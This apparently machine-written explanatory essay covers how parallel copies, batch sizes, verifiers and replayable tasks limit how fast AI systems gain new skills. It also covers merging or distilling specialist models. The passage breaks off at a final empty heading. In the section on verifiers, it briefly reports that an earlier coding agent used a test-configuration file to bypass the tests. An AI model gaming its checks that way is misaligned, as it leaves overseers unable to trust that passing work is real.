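# Exploration as a limit on AI systems acquiring new capabilities

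## Background: practising a known skill and discovering a new one

In machine learning, exploration means acting to find out what works, rather than repeating actions that already work. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the graded outcomes of its own actions. Exploration affects how quickly AI systems can gain abilities that their training data do not show them. An AI model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, and a company that has trained one model can run as many copies as it has chips for. Every copy has the skills of the original, so spreading a skill takes almost no time. It is harder to say how much copying helps when no copy has the skill yet, since the answer depends on the kind of task.

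### A thousand programmers and a thousand potters

A thousand copies of an AI system could practise coding tasks at the same time. Each task has a faulty program, a description of the fault, and tests that pass once the fault is fixed. A copy reads files, runs commands and edits the code, and the tests run after it stops. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Amazon uses for this kind of training. In two weeks of October, the system created 3.1 million sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments, some for attempts and some for grading) for 122 training runs, with a peak of 11,858 open at once. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, said it needed hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once. The attempts can run in parallel because they do not affect one another. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), for example, a project that trains agents to repair software with a visual interface,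 every attempt starts from fresh files.

Now suppose a thousand copies of the same model, each with a kiln and a pair of robot arms, try to learn how to fire the clay of one valley, under a glaze of local ash, without the pots cracking. The model's training data include plenty of writing about pottery but no record of anyone doing this work, because nobody has made one. A firing takes a day, including cooling, so the copies can try a thousand clay mixtures on the first day. But testing glazes is of little use until a mixture survives firing, and the right cooling schedule depends on the glaze. The task also comes with no ready-made tests, so somebody has to inspect the pots, and some glaze flaws appear only months later.

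A *trial* is one complete attempt at a task and its outcome, such as one repair with its test results or one firing with the resulting pots. (In machine learning, this is called a "rollout" or "episode".) A *copy* is one running instance of a model, with the same weights as the others. A *round* is a batch of trials that can run at the same time because none depends on another's results. *Serial depth* is the number of rounds that must run one after another, however many copies there are. The potters' search has a serial depth of at least three, since clay comes before glaze and glaze before cooling, and in practice each stage would take several rounds.

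A *verifier* is a program or procedure that grades a trial automatically. The simplest kind, which *ReSyn* (2026) uses for reasoning problems, returns 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else. Verifiers are imperfect even for code. When Yan and colleagues checked 500 supposedly correct reference repairs, 15 got different verdicts under different running conditions, 11 of them when the sandbox had no outgoing network access. An earlier agent had used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests.

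It also matters whether a task is *replayable*, meaning that a learner can reset it to the same starting point and try it any number of times. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, gives the example of a video game, which a system can play perhaps billions of times. Software repairs are also replayable. Pottery is roughly replayable while the clay lasts, though each attempt takes a day. A negotiation is not replayable, because the other party remembers the first attempt.

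### How graded trials change a model

A language model first learns by predicting large amounts of text, which yields a *base model*, and is then trained with reinforcement learning. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this second stage as a loop in which the training system picks a problem, runs a group of attempts at it, and updates the weights according to how good the solutions were.

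The update turns on a quantity called the advantage, which measures how much better an attempt did than the others in its group. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) gives the common form:

advantage = (grade of this attempt − mean grade of the group) / standard deviation of the group's grades

Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator so that it is never zero. If eight copies attempt the same repair and two pass, the mean grade is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. For every token, or piece of a word, that the model produced in an attempt, the training program finds the direction to move each weight to make that token more probable. It multiplies that direction by the attempt's advantage, adds up the results over the whole group, and moves the weights a small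 step along the sum. This makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the passing attempts and less likely to repeat what it did in the failing ones. The system then loads the new weights into every copy. Cursor does not divide by the standard deviation, because in a group where every attempt is equally correct, doing so would turn trivial differences into large ones.

Jiang (2025), in *The Era of Exploration*, reduces the procedure to two steps, explore and then reinforce, and points out that there is nothing to reinforce unless exploration produces at least a few good attempts. The coding copies get theirs from the base model, whose training text contained a lot of code. Jiang therefore treats that earlier training as exploration done in advance. The analogy is a good one, since much of what people write down comes from things they tried. Nobody has done this exploration for the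 potters, beyond whatever general writing about clay and fire provides.

### What "absent from training" can mean

Saying that a model lacks the data for some skill can describe quite different situations. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, sorts them with a division it credits to Herbie Bradley:

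- *Quantity*: the model needs more data of a kind it already has, such as further coding tasks at the same level of difficulty.
- *Quality*: the data show the right skill, but do not show it done well enough. Step-by-step expert solutions to hard mathematics problems would help here, and so would filtering out poor examples.
- *Coverage*: the data do not show the skill at all. A model may have seen thousands of finished financial spreadsheets and never the process of building one.

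When training data are short only in quantity, the model has a *known skill*, one for which demonstrations exist or which it already performs successfully some of the time. Practice on more tasks of the same sort can then improve it. Exploration is needed mostly when the data do not cover the skill. This gap is easy to underestimate because the data can contain a lot about a subject without showing the skill. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that this is the normal case outside programming, where the data contain descriptions and advice but no record of the steps people took to do the work. One of its examples is the board game Dominion, on which Anthropic's Claude could write compelling strategy advice without being much good at the game. Code is the major exception because the text of a program is the work itself.

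Even when there is a complete gap in coverage, the skill may not need to be discovered, because somebody may already have it. If a few old potters still work in the valley, the quickest course is to film them. Forethought estimates that a thousand people in a given job, recording their screens and wearing cameras, would produce about 300 years of experience in four months. Companies already buy demonstrations on a smaller scale. Forethought notes that OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models as training data. All of this draws on ability that exists in people or in things people have made, and the essay calls the best data obtainable from that stock the "human-quality ceiling". Above that ceiling, there is nobody to film. If the last potter died without an apprentice, or if no potter has ever made the glaze, the copies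 have to work out the technique by firing pots themselves.

A *new capability* is something a system cannot yet do and that its training data neither demonstrate nor record. This includes skills people already have, such as the unrecorded techniques of living potters, and things nobody has done, such as making a new glaze. Both are missing from the model's data, but the easiest remedy is recording for the first and exploration for the second. A forecast will underestimate the pace of progress if it assumes that every gap in the data requires a discovery, and overestimate it if it assumes that hiring the right experts can fill every gap.

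Whether a verifier can grade a skill also doesn't depend on whether anyone has it. An expert can set a problem that no human can solve and still check the answer, which is partly why Forethought expects training data to keep improving beyond human quality. For example, a computer can time a fast new program and compare its output with that of a slower version, even if no living programmer could have written the new one. Many people can calm an angry customer, but no simple program can grade how well they do it. These distinctions matter to a dispute over the *software intelligence explosion*, a hypothetical period in which AI improves AI software ever faster while the stock of chips grows little. Forethought expects data shortages to slow it without stopping it, while Reed expects that AI won't become very capable in most fields outside coding until it is deployed in the world.

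### What discovery depends on

When exploration is unavoidable, its speed depends on more than the number of explorers. *You Can't Skip Exploration* (Oliver Sourbut, 2025) names three factors that affect how much a research effort produces. Throughput is the number of trials it runs. Modelling efficiency is how much general insight the learner draws from each trial. Exploration quality is how well the learner chooses which trials to run.

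For a potter in the valley, throughput depends on the number of kilns and the days available. Modelling efficiency is how much the potter learns from a cracked pot. If the glaze has rounded edges along the crack, the crack opened before the glaze had set; if the edges are sharp, it opened during cooling. A potter who knows this can tell when the crack formed, while another would learn only that the pot broke. Exploration quality is how well the potter chooses what to fire next.

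Researchers often use *sample efficiency* to mean how little data or how few trials a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Sourbut points out that the term combines the second and third factors. The two are worth separating because a system can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, it might learn a great deal from every trial but keep choosing trials whose results it could have predicted.

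More copies raise throughput directly. They do not by themselves improve the other two factors, since a thousand models with the same weights will tend to misread a cracked pot in the same way. Greater intelligence does affect those factors. Sourbut imagines the best reasoner in the world, inhumanly fast and with as much general knowledge as everyone else combined, and argues that even this reasoner would have to run experiments to learn details that nobody yet knows. It would use its reasoning to choose better experiments, so it would need fewer. Sourbut also argues that *research taste*, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, comes mostly from experience in the relevant field, so a fine sense for glazes would not carry over to alloys. He bases this claim on general observation of how researchers learn and offers no measurement of it.

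### A bound on time

Simple arithmetic shows where extra copies stop helping. Suppose that a discovery takes N trials, that each trial lasts a time t, that k copies work on it, and that the serial depth is R. Then the total time T satisfies

max(Rt, Nt/k) ≤ T ≤ Nt/k + Rt

The lower limit has two parts. T is at least Rt, because the R rounds have to follow one another and each takes at least t. T is also at least Nt/k, because k copies sharing N trials of length t cannot finish sooner, even if no copy is ever idle. The upper limit comes from having the copies work through each round in waves of k trials, so that every wave is full except perhaps the last one in the round. There are at most N/k full waves and at most R partly empty ones, and each wave lasts t, so T is at most Nt/k + Rt. Computer scientists use the same reasoning for programs that run on many processors, calling the total amount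 of computation the work and the longest chain of dependent steps the depth.

Let the potters need 10,000 firings of one day each, in 20 rounds. (The figures are invented, to show the shape of the thing.)

| Copies | Shortest possible time | Longest time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 days (about 27 years) | 10,000 days |
| 100 | 100 days | 120 days |
| 500 | 20 days | 40 days |
| 1,000 | 20 days | 30 days |
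| 1,000,000 | 20 days | 20 days |

Going from one copy to a thousand cuts the time from 27 years to less than a month, but going from a thousand to a million saves at most ten more days, and possibly none. The benefit of adding copies falls off at around N/R copies, the average number of trials in a round, which is 500 here. Past that point, most additional copies are idle while the current round finishes, and only fewer rounds or shorter trials can save much time. However many copies there are, twenty rounds take at least 20 minutes if each trial is a one-minute software test, and at least 20 years if each trial is a crop that grows once a year.

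The bound makes one serious simplification in treating N and R as fixed and independent, because the number of trials depends on how many rounds the search may take and on how well the explorer chooses. Suppose the clay cracks above a certain temperature, which could lie at any of 1,024 points on a dial. A potter who halves the remaining range with each firing finds it in ten successive firings. The potter can finish in two rounds by spreading 31 firings evenly over the dial and then 31 more over the gap they reveal, for 62 in all. Finishing in a single round takes 1,023 firings. Spare copies can therefore reduce the number of rounds, but the number of trials rises steeply. A potter who could work out the temperature from the chemistry of the clay might need only a firing or two to confirm it.

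Rounds are also less tidy in practice than in the formula. Trials differ in length, and a person or program has to analyse the results before the next batch begins. In the training runs that Yan and colleagues describe, the learner updates the model from finished groups of attempts while other attempts are still running, so rounds overlap.

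## How much parallel practice speeds up a known skill

When many copies of a model practise a known skill together, they work in rounds. Each round ends with an update to the weights, because the next trials should come from the improved model. Extra copies allow more trials in each round, and the time this saves depends on how much it reduces the number of rounds needed. Researchers have measured this for games, text prediction and, more recently, reinforcement learning on language models.

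### One model, many copies

OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in April 2019, is a well-documented example of how many copies train one model. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a cycle of four steps:

1. Copies of the current model play games and send records of their play to a pool of up to 1,536 graphics chips.
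2. Each chip takes a random sample of the records and computes which way and how far to move each weight, a result called the *gradient*.
3. The chips average their gradients, and each applies the same average to its own set of weights, so all the sets stay identical.
4. After every 32 updates, the chips publish the new weights, and the copies playing the games switch to them.

In *data-parallel training*, each chip handles a different part of the data. The largest updates to OpenAI Five were each averaged across 2.9 million time steps, or about four and a half days of play. Language models train in much the same way, on software repairs or mathematics problems instead of games.

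### Why averaging stops helping

A single trial doesn't reliably show which weights to change. A copy that repaired a program may also have opened three irrelevant files, and its gradient makes opening those files more likely too. Other copies take different unnecessary steps, so averaging the gradients over many trials mostly cancels these out and leaves what the successful trials have in common. The typical error of the average falls with the square root of the number of trials, so a hundred times as many trials make it ten times smaller.

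Beyond some point, the extra accuracy from running more copies helps little. Even an exact gradient gives the best direction only for the model's current weights. Once those weights change, the best direction is different, and finding it takes new trials.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out where that point lies. Let G be the exact gradient, H the curvature of the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce), Σ the spread of the gradients from single examples, and B the batch size, meaning the number of examples averaged in one update. A step of size ε then changes the loss, on average, by

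−ε|G|² + ½ε²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The other two are losses, one from curvature and one from noise, and only the noise term shrinks as the batch grows. With the best choice of ε, the improvement from one step is

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG)

Doubling a very small batch nearly doubles the improvement. Doubling a very large one changes almost nothing, because curvature already limits the step. Over a whole training run, this leads to two formulas:

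S = S_min(1 + B_crit/B)

E = E_min(1 + B/B_crit)

Here S and E are the numbers of updates and trials needed to reach a given level of skill. S_min is the fewest updates needed when each can use unlimited trials, and E_min is the fewest trials needed when batches are very small. The *critical batch size*, B_crit, equals E_min/S_min. At that size, training takes twice the minimum number of both updates and trials.

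Suppose that S_min is 10,000 and B_crit is 1,000, so that E_min is 10 million:

| Trials per update | Updates | Trials in total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million |
| 100,000 | 10,100 | 1.01 billion |

If every trial in a batch has its own copy, the first tenfold increase in copies makes training 5.5 times faster. The second makes it a further 1.8 times faster, and the third saves only 8 percent of the time while using nine times as many trials. The run needs at least 10,000 updates, its serial depth, however many copies are used.

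The derivation is rough. It assumes a well-chosen step size for every batch size, and McCandlish and colleagues themselves describe many of its assumptions as unfounded. The resulting curve still fitted most of their training runs well.

### How large the critical batch is

In those 2018 experiments, the critical batch ranged from 20 images, for a small network that compressed pictures of house numbers, to more than 10 million observations, for five-a-side Dota. The Dota figure is less certain because the team lacked the resources to run the game at a full range of batch sizes. Harder tasks generally had larger critical batches. McCandlish and colleagues suspected that single gradients were noisier in five-a-side Dota than in the one-against-one version because the five-a-side game has a greater variety of situations. The critical batch also typically grew at least tenfold during training.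 As a model improves, the exact gradient shrinks while the noise stays about the same, so finding the right direction takes more averaging.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch directly for text prediction. They continued training saved versions of two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, for 2 billion tokens at each of several batch sizes. They looked for the largest batch that did no worse than the smaller ones. This critical batch was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, with a similar pattern for both models. The 2018 shortcut of estimating it from gradient noise gave answers that were too low by several orders of magnitude. The general shape of the 2018 theory has therefore held up better than its method of prediction. By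 starting with small batches and enlarging them as the critical batch grew, Merrill and colleagues trained the smaller model with 43 percent fewer updates and a slightly better result.

*Power Lines* (2025) finds that the critical batch size also grows as a power of the number of training tokens, and cites an earlier fit with an exponent of 0.47. On that fit, a hundred times as much data allows batches about nine times larger, so the run still needs around eleven times as many updates in series. Running more copies in parallel can therefore handle only part of the extra work.

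Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* that reinforcement learning on language models also has a limit. At Tencent, they trained a model with 30 billion weights on mathematics problems until it scored about 77 percent on a competition for American school students. Every update used eight attempts at each problem, and the hardware stayed the same.

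| Attempts per update | Updates to target | Attempts in total | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 2,048 | 60 | 122,880 | 9.5 |
| 4,096 | 30 | 122,880 | 8.8 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.7 |
| 32,768 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 |

Doubling the batch size, up to 8,192 attempts per batch, halved the number of updates without requiring more attempts overall. Beyond that size, the model needed 1.6 times as many attempts. These counts are approximate because Li and colleagues tested the model only at intervals. Training time fell at first because larger batches kept the same chips busier. A company that added chips as it increased the batch size could have saved more time. The result depended on increasing the step size in proportion to the square root of the batch size. When the team doubled the batch size without changing the step size, the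 model needed 67 percent more attempts.

The model in the table could already solve the training problems some of the time, and it needed only 15 rounds of practice to reach the target. With so few rounds, the whole process would be short even if each trial were fairly long.

Many training programs split each batch into parts and update the weights on each part in turn. Li, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Two Clocks*, tested this with eight updates per batch on a much smaller mathematics model. As they raised the learning rate tenfold, making each step longer, the critical batch fell from about 9,000 attempts to about 2,000. Longer steps can therefore partly substitute for bigger batches, so a team that already takes long steps has less use for extra copies. Starting with 512 attempts per batch and later switching to 4,096 or 8,192 came close to the best result from any fixed batch size.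 This matches the pattern in text prediction, where small batches are enough at first and large ones become useful later.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar range for a different skill. A detection score rose from 0.18 with batches of 128 to 0.81 with batches of 1,024, and was 0.85 with batches of both 2,048 and 4,096.

In these experiments, a language model practising one kind of problem could make good use of between one thousand and ten thousand simultaneous attempts. A run that mixes many kinds of task could probably use more, if variety makes gradients noisier, as McCandlish and colleagues suspected it did for Dota. None of the three studies tested such a mix.

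### Lifetimes of practice in hours and months

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from the 2010s, is one of the best-known cases of mass practice. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting from random moves and knowing only the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that training used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games and another 64 to update the network. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours, and played 44 million games of chess in nine hours. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play as many.

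In those nine hours, AlphaZero went through 700,000 updates, one after another, compared with 15 in the Tencent experiment, partly because AlphaZero began with no skill. The updates fit into nine hours because the computers completed more than 20 a second. At one a day, they would have taken about 1,900 years. Fast simulation contributed as much to AlphaZero's speed as the number of chips did.

OpenAI Five learned Dota, a slower game in which a match lasts about 45 minutes. The training machines ran the game at half speed to fit in more matches at once. OpenAI reported that the system played about 45,000 years of Dota in ten months, which is about 54,000 times faster than real time. In a public trial in April 2019, it won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games.

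The copies sent in fragments of about 34 seconds of play and fetched new weights roughly once a minute. Waiting for whole matches to finish would have allowed only one update every two hours. The reward made it easier to learn from fragments because it counted events within a match, such as deaths and gathered resources, as well as the final result. Berner and colleagues found that learning slowed significantly when the fragments came from weights about eight versions old, a delay of only a few minutes.

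They also measured how much extra machines sped up training. In small early-training experiments, a batch eight times larger reached the same level of skill about 2.5 times faster. By the formula for S, this corresponds to a critical batch of about 270,000 time steps, or 1.3 million observations if each of the five heroes counts separately, far below the 10 million or more in the 2018 paper. The experiments covered only the first week or so of training, when critical batches tend to be small, and the team did not adjust the step size for each batch. They expected the benefit to grow later in training. They estimated that even a 2.5-fold speedup cut a later training run from five months to two.

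### What the task has to allow

All of these gains come from tasks that can be replayed, that have an automatic verifier, and that the system already completes on some attempts. The verifier has to be automatic because nobody could judge 44 million games of chess by hand.

The last condition follows from the advantage formula. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, or all eight succeed, every grade equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. The Tencent team therefore dropped the problems that their model always or never solved, which left 4,853. If a model solves a problem half the time, 99 percent of groups of eight will contain both successes and failures. At a success rate of 1 percent, only about 8 percent of groups will, so most of the practice is wasted. At a success rate of zero, running more copies of the model brings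 no progress.

Self-play avoids this difficulty because one of the two copies succeeds in every chess game that isn't drawn, however badly both play. AlphaZero could therefore start from random moves and still have wins to learn from. Few tasks outside competitive games guarantee successes in this way.

### Computer use and the replay problem

AI systems improved much faster at coding than at computer use, which means operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. This happened even though computer use seems to meet all three conditions. A program can check, for example, whether an order went through or a form reached the tax office. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), argues that an underrated reason for the slower progress is that the tasks are hard to replay. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of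 a faulty program, but Amazon would detect and block them if they kept buying things through its checkout. Patel calls the missing property "grindability" and considers it as important as a verifier, because current models need so many trials to learn anything.

Patel gives two other reasons for the lag. Models are trained on much less good image and video data than text early on, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens of context. These explanations are hard to separate from the replay problem because all three predict slow progress on screens and fast progress on code.

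The gap has narrowed very quickly since mid-2026. In July, Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) reported a best completion rate of 20.6 percent on OSWorld-V2, a benchmark of long computer tasks. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reported that an agent called Sai had reached 73 percent by late August. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because Steelman Labs counted only tasks completed in full. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reported scores of 98 percent for three models on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The models used only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes.

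The claim that computer use lags is therefore out of date for current office software. Patel's explanation for the earlier lag could still be right, and the essay allows for the lag to end. Developers can build replicas of Gmail, Slack or a shop and let agents practise in them. Patel describes this work as currently slow and labour-intensive, but expects computer use to improve greatly once AI systems can write faithful replicas themselves. Rebuilding a complex application would also give the AI systems good coding practice.

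Researchers at Microsoft Research and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill are already pursuing a version of this idea, using "fake computers" to teach AI systems computer use. *「假电脑」教AI用电脑，出的题连GPT-6 Astra都做不对* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes the work and reports that some of the resulting tasks are too hard even for GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models.

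The benchmark scores don't show whether replicas caused the recent jump, since better vision or more general training could also have caused it. Artificial Analysis found that models lost the remaining points mostly by misreading the screen, which fits the shortage of image data better than the replay problem. Benchmarks also favour tasks that an examiner can set up repeatedly, and Patel would expect models to do well on those tasks.

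Replicas have to be realistic to be useful. Steelman Labs blamed the disappointing performance of earlier agents partly on benchmarks with mostly static environments, clean text descriptions and few possible actions. Systems had scored up to 97.4 percent on those benchmarks. Grading can also be too lenient. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) checked more than 2,800 intermediate goals across about 300 computer tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7 percent by that measure, against 83.4 percent on the original OSWorld benchmark, which checks only the final state.

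A replica of a shop's website needs the pages, the basket and a record of orders, and a program can reset all of these in moments. Patel's harder examples include winning court cases and building a business. Those outcomes depend on other people and on months of events, so a replica would have to simulate much more than software.

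## How copies share what each has learned separately

Once one copy of a model has learned a skill, every other copy can get it through a file transfer. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each is a 140-gigabyte file, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can move in about two minutes. After that, the copies need only the computing power to run. People each have to learn the skill themselves. Dwarkesh Patel notes that employers often say new employees take six months or more to become productive on balance. At six months each, every thousand new employees need a combined 500 years of learning.

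Copying transfers the whole model and replaces whatever was there before. Suppose one copy has spent a month learning about clay while another learned about glazes. Loading the first copy's weights into the second would give it the skill with clay but erase its skill with glazes. When all the copies practise one shared task, the training system avoids this by averaging their updates, so their weights never differ. Copies that have learned different things need some other way to combine what they learned.

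### Ten copies and ten lessons

Ten copies of a model could each spend an hour on a different lesson, with one studying kiln repair, another watching cooking videos, and a third learning to haggle. Can a single model end up with all ten lessons and be no worse than a model that took them in sequence over ten hours?

Two copies cannot usefully take separate lessons at the same time if one lesson builds on the other, whatever method they use to share what they learn. A pupil who has never met multiplication, for example, gets little from an hour on exponents. The prospects look better for unrelated lessons, since developers routinely train models on mixtures of subjects. Brains provide little evidence either way, because no animal can split into copies and merge again.

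### Written notes

The simplest method is for each copy to write down what it learned. A program then gives every copy the notes, or the relevant ones, in later sessions. Combining ten sets of notes only takes a shared folder, and no copy loses anything it already had.

Notes work well for facts. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, asked a model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. Unaided, it got no answers right. When it was given the correct Wikipedia article with each question, 91 percent of its answers were right in every detail. This is the best case for notes, because the search always found the right article.

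Skills are harder to write down. Patel compares the method to teaching the saxophone by having each student try once, write notes on what went wrong, and pass the notes to another student who has never played.

Notes also take up a lot of working memory. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, each token in the context window (the text a model can have in view at once) needs 320 kilobytes, by Patel's figures, whereas the weights hold only 0.075 bits per token of training text. The largest context windows hold about two million tokens, and filling one at 320 kilobytes per token would take 640 gigabytes, more than four times the size of the model.

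### Pooled records and catastrophic forgetting

Developers can instead collect the records of all ten copies and train one model on them. They have to mix the subjects because of *catastrophic forgetting*, the sudden loss of old skills when a network learns new ones. A network uses the same weights for many skills. Training on glazes adjusts each weight to reduce errors about glazes, regardless of the effect on errors about clay, so it can greatly change weights that the clay skill depended on. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and large language models still have the problem.

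Mixing old examples into training makes errors on them count again, but the examples must have been kept. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) describes models that the German manufacturer Bosch uses to predict when machines need maintenance. The models had to cover 25 product configurations over five years, and high-volume factories often produce too much sensor data to keep it all and retrain repeatedly. Methods designed to limit forgetting reduced cost-related measures by more than 40 percent compared with the alternatives.

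Learning one subject can interfere with learning another, even when all the data is pooled. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) compared reinforcement learning on mixed subjects with learning them in turn, using the same number of updates. Both methods suffered from interference, and the mixed models consistently did worse than the best specialists. Changing the proportions of the mixture did not solve the problem. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), pooled training took less computing time than merging specialists and produced similar scores, but the pooled model became much worse at checking individual steps of reasoning.

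A useful record also has to separate the few lessons of a session from everything else that happened. Patel argues against training a model to predict everything that appeared in a session, since people don't get better at a job by memorising a transcript of each day.

### Merging specialists

If the copies have already trained separately, developers can combine the weights themselves. Let θ₀ be the weights that all the copies started from and θᵢ the weights of copy i after training. The merged model is

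θ = θ₀ + λ[(θ₁ − θ₀) + (θ₂ − θ₀) + … + (θₙ − θ₀)]

where λ is a number, usually below 1, that keeps the combined change from becoming too large. This takes minutes and needs no data. It does require every copy to have started from the same model.

*Multi-teacher on-policy distillation* combines the specialists' behaviour instead of their weights. For example, a student model answers a coding question, and the coding specialist computes the probability it would have given each possible token at every point in that answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. "On-policy" means that the student generates the answers, so training corrects the student's own mistakes.

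Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, compared these two methods with pooled training. They started with one model of 4 billion weights and used reinforcement learning to train five specialists from it, one each for mathematics, science, coding, following instructions and using software tools.

| Model | Average score | GPU-hours to combine | GPU-hours in total |
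|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.0 | – | – |
| Five specialists, each in its own field | 63.9 | – | 5,220 |
| Merged weights | 63.7 | almost none | 5,220 |
| Pooled training, no specialists | 62.3 | 3,042 | 3,042 |
| Distillation from the specialists | 63.3 | 741 | 5,960 |

The three methods had similar average scores, and on a model twice the size pooled training did best. But the merged and pooled models were weaker at following instructions. On one test of that skill, the specialist scored 49.0 and the distilled model 47.3, while the merged model scored 41.0 and the pooled one 39.8. Mathematics, science and coding mostly helped one another, but the weight changes for following instructions were almost at right angles to the rest. With λ set to 0.6, the merged model therefore moved only about 60 percent as far in that direction as the specialist had, and it kept roughly 60 percent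 of the specialist's gain. The pooled model scored low because only 19 percent of its training examples were about following instructions, and practice in the other fields did not make up for that.

Merging also works less well when specialists have moved further from their starting point. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, merging recovered about 97 percent of the specialists' average gain. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) merged five specialists in visual tasks, trained by imitation as well as reinforcement learning, and recovered 74 percent. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) merged six specialists from the Chinese video company Kuaishou that had diverged substantially during large-scale training. The best merge recovered only 42 percent, and imitating the specialists' correct answers recovered even less, at 11 percent.

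Liang and colleagues then started distillation from the average of all the weights, and recovered 97 percent of the gain. Averaging makes the student similar enough to its teachers for their corrections to be useful. The full gain was only 3.6 points, so small differences in score change these percentages a lot. Chang and colleagues got a similar result, though. A short distillation raised their merged model from 67.6 to 69.8, compared with 70.9 for the best specialist in each field.

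AI companies already use these methods to build the models they release. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) cites Cohere's Command A as a model made by averaging separate specialists, and warns that merged models can behave inconsistently without further training. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes distilling twelve specialists into one model. The developers wanted only to match the specialists, so they gave up the chance to surpass them.

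Combining specialists made the model answer correctly more often but did not expand the range of problems it could solve. When Wu and colleagues gave each model 32 attempts at each problem from a mathematics competition, the starting model solved about as many problems as each of the three combined models.

### Learning from a session

The specialists in these experiments had practised on thousands of graded problems. A copy that has spent an hour with a customer has one transcript and often no grade. *On-policy self-distillation* could still learn from it, by training a model to predict what it would have predicted with the whole session in view. The same model acts as both teacher and student:

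1. The student answers a question without seeing the session.
2. The teacher, with the session in view, computes how likely it would have been to produce each token of that answer.
3. The training program moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The quantity to reduce is the average, over the student's own answers, of

log [ P(answer | question) / P(answer | question, session) ]

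A copy of the model with a session in its context window can serve as the teacher for a student copy without it. Training reduces the difference between their answers, which is zero when the student answers just as it would with the session in view. Suppose a session showed that a certain glaze survives only if the kiln cools overnight. When asked how long to cool the kiln, the student might give "overnight" a probability of 10 percent and the teacher 80 percent. Training raises the student's probability towards 80 percent, and the lesson then no longer needs space in the context window. Ten sessions would provide ten such teachers for one student.

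Shenfeld and colleagues tested the method with expert demonstrations in place of sessions. One model learned in turn to answer chemistry questions, use software tools and reason about medical cases, and it kept each skill as it learned the next. With ordinary imitation training, performance on each skill fell as soon as training on the next began. On questions about the natural disasters, self-distillation got 89 percent of answers fully correct, compared with 80 percent for imitation. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year, self-distillation scored 98 percent and imitation 80 percent.

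Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as imitation and four times as long. It also depends on how much a model can learn just by reading. A model with 3 billion weights was too weak a teacher, and imitation worked better. Self-distillation scored four points higher than imitation at 7 billion weights and seven points higher at 14 billion.

Results from a longer sequence of tasks are much less encouraging. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reported that a variant whose teacher is given feedback on earlier attempts learned coding and damaged other skills less than ordinary reinforcement learning did. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained that variant on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. It learned faster at first, reaching 56 percent in mathematics compared with 45 percent for reinforcement learning. By the end,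 its mathematics score had dropped to 34 percent, about where it began, and its tool-use score to 10 percent. A version with a frequently updated teacher fell almost to zero after the third subject. Ordinary reinforcement learning ended above the starting model in every category.

Wang and colleagues attribute the failures partly to how detailed the teacher's corrections are. Because the teacher comments on every token, the student also picks up the teacher's mistakes and stylistic habits. If the teacher is then updated from the student, these errors can reinforce themselves. In training on mathematics alone, updating the teacher only every ten steps raised the average score from 65 to 72.

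The two sets of experiments differed in their tasks, models and teachers, so they don't directly contradict each other. A teacher that has just read an expert's answer to the same question is unusually reliable. A copy's own session may contain false starts and wrong conclusions, so the results of Wang and colleagues are the better guide to learning from unchecked sessions.

### Together or in turn

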